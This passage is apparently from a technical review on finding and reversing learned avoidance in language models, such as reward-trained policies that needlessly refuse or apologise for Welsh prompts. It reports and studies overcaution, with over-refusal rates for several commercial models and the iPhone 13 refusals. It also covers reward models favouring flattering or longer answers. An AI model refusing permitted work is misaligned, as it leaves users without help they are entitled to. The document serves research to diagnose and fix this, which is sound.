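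The method would probably miss a rare prompt feature. It uses only the difference between two answers, so it can't detect anything they share, such as both being in Welsh. It also describes a whole dataset with only 32 features, so it seems unlikely that one of them would represent something that occurs once in a thousand pairs. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues give as an example appears in 4% of pairs. A developer could run the method on Welsh prompts alone, but would first need a reason to single them out.

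*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same kind of network to features inside a reward model. GPT-4o describes the text that activates each feature, and the researchers sort the features by whether they tend to appear with preferred or rejected answers. This shows only correlation, so a feature linked to rejected answers would still need a causal check.

### Tracing a score to training examples

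Once a developer knows that a reward model favours apologies in Welsh, the next question is which training examples are responsible. Removing each example and retraining would give an answer, but it would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result from gradients:

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on one training comparison $d$, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how the rest of the data would limit a change. If $\mathcal{I}(d)$ is positive, giving $d$ more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. For Welsh, that set could contain pairs in which a good attempt is preferred to an apology.

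$H$ is far too large to calculate for a language model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, therefore approximated its inverse and compressed each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 examples, compressing the gradients took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores took another minute and a half.

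Two experiments tested influence scores on reward models built on Llama 3 8B, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. In one, 6.56% of the labels were changed to favour longer answers, and in the other, 4.17% were changed to favour flattering ones. Influence scores found the changed labels with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. An AUC of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen changed label had a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one 80% of the time.

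Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing examples to review, but 38 of the 100 suspicious labels were correct, so a developer shouldn't delete examples based on their scores alone.

A trusted set of fifty examples was enough in these experiments, which helps when a language has few available raters. But the trusted set has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took it from another dataset, the AUC for length fell to 0.620. They tested two common biases, and a rare prompt feature could be harder to trace. Their formula also uses the comparison loss, so it can't trace a penalty that applies equally to every answer to a prompt.

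Newer work uses similar estimates to choose training data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties (pairs of answers that count as equally good) by how much each would change a model's reliance on a spurious feature. It also describes Patterning, a related method that weights preference pairs differently to change a reward model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

### Deserved clusters and very rare features

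A significant cluster of penalties can be entirely fair, for example because the model makes more mistakes in Welsh. To check, the developer could have Welsh readers grade the answers for accuracy, then compare penalty rates for Welsh and English answers with the same grade. If the rates match, the raters were probably fair. The policy could still learn from those penalties to avoid Welsh, but overturning them would reward wrong answers.

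Very rare features have the opposite problem, because they can't reach significance even if raters penalise every sample. The table shows the smallest number of samples that could pass a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.05 if all of them drew penalties:

| Overall penalty rate | 1 test | 1,000 tests | 50,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 30% | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 20 |

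Less extreme clusters take many more samples to detect. If the overall penalty rate is 30% and the true rate for samples with a given feature is 50%, a developer running 50,000 tests needs about 190 samples with that feature for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 Welsh samples, the chance is below 1%. It rises to about 18% if the developer tests only 50 languages, instead of every word and name as well, and chooses them before looking at the penalties.

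A developer can also combine rare features, for example by testing all Celtic languages together, although this could hide a problem that affects only one of them. Minimal pairs avoid the shortage of data, because even if a name occurred only four times in training, the developer can write hundreds of new prompts that contain it and score the answers with the reward model.

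## How to find and reverse avoidance in a trained model

A policy may not have learned to apologise to Siôn even if the reward model scores those apologies higher, so a researcher has to test the policy itself. Four checks can each rule out a different explanation.

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | That the evasions came from chance or from the rest of the prompt |
| Checkpoints from before, during and after reward training | That the behaviour is older than reward training |
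| Probability of a known good answer | That the model never had the ability to answer |
| Internal representations | Little by themselves, but they can suggest which penalised prompts to examine |

### Minimal pairs on the policy

Suppose a researcher gives the policy 100 pairs of requests and samples one answer to each request. The two requests in a pair are identical except that one names Siôn and the other Simon. The policy evades both requests in 6 pairs, only the one naming Siôn in 21, only the one naming Simon in 3, and neither in 70.

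The 76 pairs with matching results don't help to show which name draws more evasions. If the name made no difference, each of the other 24 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 3, in either direction, would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{24}{k}\,0.5^{24} = \frac{2 \times 2{,}325}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.0003$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Here the policy evades 27% of the requests about Siôn and 9% of those about Simon, so the effect size, which the test does not measure, is 18 percentage points.

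The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which they wouldn't be if the researcher had made all 100 by rewording five requests. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about one sum in dozens of ways. It wrongly answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never answered "No" to "Can 2+5=7?"

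The researcher also has to decide what counts as evasive. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without answering the question. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on 95.2% of the responses that the second model classified. A test for Welsh would also need a category for good answers in the wrong language.

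A Welsh prompt may also simply be harder than its English partner. Running the same pairs on a model with different training is one way to check. Murray and colleagues formatted 1,500 logic questions like a data-extraction task, which was common in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B's results hardly changed, so the new layout hadn't made the questions much harder in general.

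### Comparing checkpoints

Running the same pairs on intermediate checkpoints of the model shows when the behaviour arose. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released the checkpoints and the training data. They sampled 100 answers to each of 120 harmful requests, with and without a harmless formatting instruction at the end, such as a word limit. After supervised fine-tuning, the model almost never complied with either version. After DPO, it complied with 7.63% of the requests that had the instruction and still refused nearly all of those without it.

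This behaviour is unwanted compliance rather than avoidance, but a test for avoidance needs the same design. Comparing prompts links the behaviour to the formatting instruction, and comparing checkpoints links it to DPO.

Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 gives very short answers in some languages with little training text. When asked in English how many planets there are, it named all eight and explained what happened to Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number. The checkpoints suggest that reward training didn't cause this, because the short answers were already present after supervised fine-tuning. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning removed them, so someone who tested only the final model could easily have blamed reward training.

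Checkpoints from mid-training can reveal avoidance before it shows up in the answers. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. At each stage, they added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, although the model's general ability was intact. The list includes "No,", which can also begin an ordinary answer, so the measure works best on prompts where an ordinary answer wouldn't start that way.

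The timing can also count against a suspected cause. If penalised Welsh answers entered training only halfway through, they can't have caused apologies that became common in the first half. But many things change between two checkpoints, so the right timing doesn't prove that the penalties were responsible.

### The probability of a known good answer

If the policy apologises in Welsh, it may have lost the tendency to attempt an answer, or it may be unable to write one. To separate these explanations, a researcher can take a good Welsh answer and calculate how likely each model is to produce it:

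$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so the test works even if the policy always apologises. It helps to separate the first token from the rest, because an apology and an attempt usually part ways at the start. These are invented results for a 50-token answer:

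| Case | First token, reference model | First token, policy | Other 49 tokens, reference model | Other 49 tokens, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts suppressed | −1 | −7 | −39 | −41 |
| Ability lost in training | −1 | −1 | −39 | −120 |
| Never able to answer | −1 | −7 | −190 | −195 |

In the first row, the policy is about 400 times less likely than the reference model to begin the good answer, but only about seven times less likely to finish it once it has begun. That sevenfold gap is spread over 49 tokens, so the typical probability of each later token is only slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.45 in the reference model. In the last row, the typical probability is only 0.02 in both models, which suggests that neither could write this answer. The researcher can check the first case directly by giving the policy the first few words of an answer and letting it continue.

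Reward training can lower the probability of even unrelated answers, as ordinary DPO did in Mouiche and Bahi's experiment with Pythia-410M. A drop in the probability of the Welsh answer is therefore weak evidence of avoidance unless the probability of a matching English answer fell by less.

A low probability may also mean only that the model would have phrased the answer differently. The researcher should use several good answers, including some that the reference model wrote. It also helps to score a copy of each answer with one fact changed. If both models give the correct version a higher probability than the altered one, they probably have the knowledge, even if both probabilities are low.

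This test follows from how language models assign probabilities, but no published study seems to have used it to diagnose learned avoidance. The closest measure is the refusal probability that Lu and colleagues track, which doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

### What internal representations can add

At each layer, a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Using this measure, Xue and colleagues found that refused questions lay closer to refusal triggers than answered ones did. For each question, they took the activations at the last token, from the 15th layer upwards, and averaged their similarity to the 5 to 20 nearest triggers.

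The same calculation could show whether evaded prompts are close to penalised ones. Any two Welsh prompts are likely to be fairly similar because of their shared language, so the useful comparison is whether the Welsh prompts that the policy evades are closer to the penalised ones than the Welsh prompts it answers.

Lu and colleagues used a measure more closely tied to training. It estimates how much an update on one prompt would change the first token of the answer to another. By this measure, harmless prompts that sound dangerous stayed highly similar to harmful ones throughout fine-tuning, which helps explain why refusals spread between them. The researchers compared only 25 prompts of each kind, and they approximated the measure because computing it exactly would need too much memory.

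A different approach looks for a direction in the activations that goes with refusing:

$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{refused}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{answered}})$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for a prompt. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises how this idea has developed. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one such direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later researchers found families of directions with this effect, and a separate direction for whether the model represents a request as harmful.

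The main difficulty in diagnosing avoidance is that different reasons for refusing look alike inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One prompt in each set asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private number. The model should answer the other two.

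In six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds differed mainly in the upper layers. High activity along a refusal direction therefore suggests that the model will decline, but is weak evidence about whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to avoid the request.

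Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that refusal directions differed across 11 categories, including incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the categories unrelated to safety, so a model that has learned to apologize when prompted in Welsh might still do so after an ordinary refusal direction is removed.

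Classifiers trained on activations can also succeed for the wrong reason. Maskey and colleagues trained one that perfectly distinguished needless refusals from intended ones, starting at the earliest layers. They suspect it had picked up differences in wording, because the two sets of prompts came from different sources. A classifier for avoided prompts could do equally well just by detecting Welsh, if the avoided prompts are the ones in Welsh.

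Researchers are still making basic comparisons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding no earlier study that used one method and matched prompts to compare ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. None of this work deals with refusals triggered by a rare name or language.

### Choosing prompts when the feature is unknown

All four checks start from a suspected feature. If there isn't one, it makes more sense to list languages, scripts, names, formats and topics, and test each at least a few times, than to draw a large random sample of prompts. A random sample of 350 prompts has only a 30% chance of including a given feature that occurs in one prompt in a thousand, and a single evasion would be easy to overlook. Features with suspicious penalty counts in the reward data should be tested first.

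Even a keyword search of the training data can help. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 refused a wide range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and that its supervised training data included several refusals to give technical details of that phone. The model probably didn't refuse for lack of knowledge, because the phone came out in 2021 and the underlying model's knowledge runs to December 2023. This is one of the closest published examples to a name that triggers refusals by accident. However, the model learned from written refusals rather than penalties, and the researchers didn't retrain it without those refusals.

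An automated search called SURF found the iPhone problem. It starts with a list of attributes that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or mentioning cars. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. Another model then scores the target model's answers for a chosen fault, such as a needless refusal. The next round favours attributes from the highest-scoring prompts.

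The search worked on some commercial models from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each needlessly refused all 75 of their final prompts, while Gemini 3 needlessly refused 13% of its 75 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 1%. These figures measure the search's success, not how often ordinary users would be refused.

SURF could still miss a rare feature. After the first round, it draws only on attributes that have already appeared in a high-scoring prompt. With a list of 100,000 attributes, even 15 separate searches would have at most about a 24% chance of trying a particular one in the first round. A developer worried about rare languages should therefore test each one deliberately before letting the search narrow.

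Some evasions are too infrequent to notice even on the right prompt. Logit-difference amplification makes them more visible by exaggerating whatever training changed:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

The $z$ values are the logits of the two checkpoints, and $\alpha$ sets how much to exaggerate the difference between them. If an apology is treated as a single choice and training raised its chance from 0.1% to 1%, then $\alpha = 2$ raises it to about 51%. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites both a 2025 article by Aranguri and McGrath on finding rare behaviours this way and a section on the method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt must still contain the feature that sets off the behaviour.

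Researchers can also train a small network called a crosscoder on the activations of two models and look for features that appear in only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends this as a first step towards finding unexpected behaviours, followed by careful validation. The validation matters because an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the crosscoder was trained (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

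### Four ways to reverse avoidance

Reversing the behaviour can also be the best test of its cause. The remedies differ in how much a success would show.

| Remedy | If evasion falls, did the penalties cause it? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or relabel suspect penalties | Probably, if a control run doesn't have the same effect | Unwanted compliance in OLMo 2 |
| Add good answers on matched prompts | Unclear, because this could work whatever the cause | Needless refusals in several models |
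| Sample the avoided prompts more often | Unclear, but too few attempts may have kept the behaviour going | No direct test seems to exist |
| Weaken updates on unlikely answers | Possibly, if the only change was to the penalties | Answer probabilities under Gate-DPO |

The first and last remedies require repeating reward training from the checkpoint before it. The other two need less compute because they can start from the finished model.

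### Removing or relabelling penalties

Xiao and Aranguri tried to remove OLMo 2's unwanted compliance by changing its DPO data. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they measured how the earlier model's activations differed between the accepted and the rejected answer. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the activation difference between harmful and harmless replies to 150 test prompts. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer preferred to a refusal.

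They then removed 30,000 pairs, or swapped which answer counted as preferred, and repeated DPO. The table gives the share of requests with a formatting instruction that the new models complied with:

| How the 30,000 pairs were chosen | Pairs removed | Preferences swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the data | 7.63% | 7.63% |
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Similar gradients | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity ratings from a language model | 3.61% | 3.73% |
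| Similar activations | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the pairs with similar activations cut compliance by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs had much less effect, which is strong evidence that the chosen pairs contributed to the behaviour. The swapping result is harder to interpret because swapping random pairs also cut compliance by about a third, so the 78% drop alone would overstate the effect of the chosen pairs.

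A test for Welsh would need the same kind of control. One run would leave out the suspect penalties on Welsh prompts, and another would leave out the same number of penalties on other prompts. Each should be repeated with several random seeds, because even runs on identical data can behave differently.

Ranking the pairs by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for toxicity ratings, but every test also required a full DPO run. Removing pairs didn't noticeably harm mathematics or instruction-following. Swapping them reduced the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.2%, and swapping random pairs reduced it by about as much. Needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removal and to 11.2% after swapping. The standard errors were nearly 2 points, so some of the increase could be due to chance.

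Twenty language models wrote the answers in the DPO data, and four of them contributed an unusually large share of the suspect pairs. Removing all data from those four reduced compliance to 1.17%, the best result. If one harsh rater supplied most of the Welsh penalties, removing all of that person's ratings might similarly work better than removing individual ones.

Another experiment shows that removing examples doesn't have to undo the behaviour they were meant to teach. Tülu 3's data included about 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to deny true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples that accepted true claims. Both changes reduced the false denials, and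 every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The models were trained with supervised learning, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in training with penalties.

Removing penalties is riskier if they were deserved. A developer who leaves out every penalty on Welsh answers also loses the signal that discouraged mistakes in Welsh. If the suspect examples concern a minority group and include insults, leaving them out could lead the model to produce insults again. Correcting the labels one at a time is safer than swapping them in bulk, but it requires people who can judge the answers.

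### Adding good answers

The 248 matched examples in Xue and colleagues' experiments sharply reduced needless refusals but also made the models less safe. Lu and colleagues similarly added 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, with helpful answers, to supervised training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of OR-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 34% to 53%, and safety stayed at 95%. For Llama 3 8B the share stayed at 59%, and for the smallest model it fell slightly, from 72% to 69%. Adding good answers therefore doesn't always help with prompts that differ from the examples.

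The same 250 prompts helped more when, before teaching the model to refuse, Lu and colleagues trained its middle layers to represent them differently from 500 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of OR-Bench prompts and Llama 3 8B answered 85%, with safety within two points of its earlier level. Answer quality fell, with a judge model preferring the new models' answers to those of the ordinarily trained ones only about 46% of the time.

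For a rare language such as Welsh, the obvious training examples are good answers to the prompts on which the model was penalized. People could write these answers, or the reference model could generate them if it could answer such prompts before reward training. The main expense is finding someone to check them. The examples should also include some questions the model can't answer, paired with honest apologies, or it may learn to guess whenever a prompt is in Welsh.

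### More attempts and weaker penalties

Because of the hot stove effect, a policy that nearly always apologises may attempt too few answers for it to recover. In the earlier example with 20 Welsh prompts and an evasion rate of 99.9%, repeating every prompt 50 times would raise the expected number of attempts per pass from 0.16 to only 8, and would take 50 times as much compute.

A more efficient way is to supply the first words of a Welsh answer and let the policy finish it. But if training then updates the policy only on the words it generated, the policy may get better at finishing Welsh answers without becoming more likely to start one. The developer could fix this by adding the best completed answers, including their openings, to supervised training.

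More attempts can also increase avoidance at first. Suppose a good answer earns +1, a bad one −1 and an apology 0, and 30% of attempts are good. An attempt then earns −0.4 on average, less than an apology. If the policy apologises half the time, one average update with step size 1 raises the share of good answers from 15% to 18%, but also that of apologies from 50% to 55%. Developers should check how the reward treats apologies before collecting more samples. If they lower the reward for apologies across all prompts, the model may also fail to admit ignorance when it should.

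Gate-DPO weakens the push against answers that are already unlikely. This could help prevent avoidance by keeping good Welsh answers from becoming too rare to sample, but it wouldn't restore answers that training has already suppressed. It would also weaken the push against harmful answers once they became unlikely, so a developer might want to exempt safety data. Gate-DPO's published tests didn't measure refusals.

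### Fixes that leave the parameters unchanged

Developers can also suppress evasions while the model is in use, for example by removing a refusal direction from its activations. When Maskey and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, needless refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but intended refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%. A version of the method adapted to each task removed the needless refusals entirely and left intended ones at 30%. The needless refusals came from only two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, and each figure is from a single run.

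Changing activations can reduce quality too. Lu and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B. The model then answered more OR-Bench prompts (71%, the same as with their own training method), but the judge model chose its answers only 36% of the time.

The simplest fix is a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before every conversation, such as "Answer Welsh questions in Welsh." OpenAI used one to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex. The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so any link that training created between Welsh and apologies remains. The apologies can return when a customer uses the model without the instruction, or when a long conversation weakens its effect.

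Murray and colleagues found that Anthropic's published system prompts made the faults they had discovered in Claude models much less common, but didn't eliminate them. Part of the effect may have little to do with what the instructions say, since any added text may make a prompt less like the short questions on which the model learned the habit. Tülu 3 denied fewer true claims about inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if they were on unrelated subjects. Even ten examples of the model rejecting a claim about an invention reduced the problem more than a single example of it accepting a true claim did.

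A developer should run the minimal pairs with and without the system prompt. If the model answers well in Welsh only when the instruction is present, it still has the ability after reward training. The developer can then collect those answers, have a Welsh reader check them, and train the model on them with the instruction removed.
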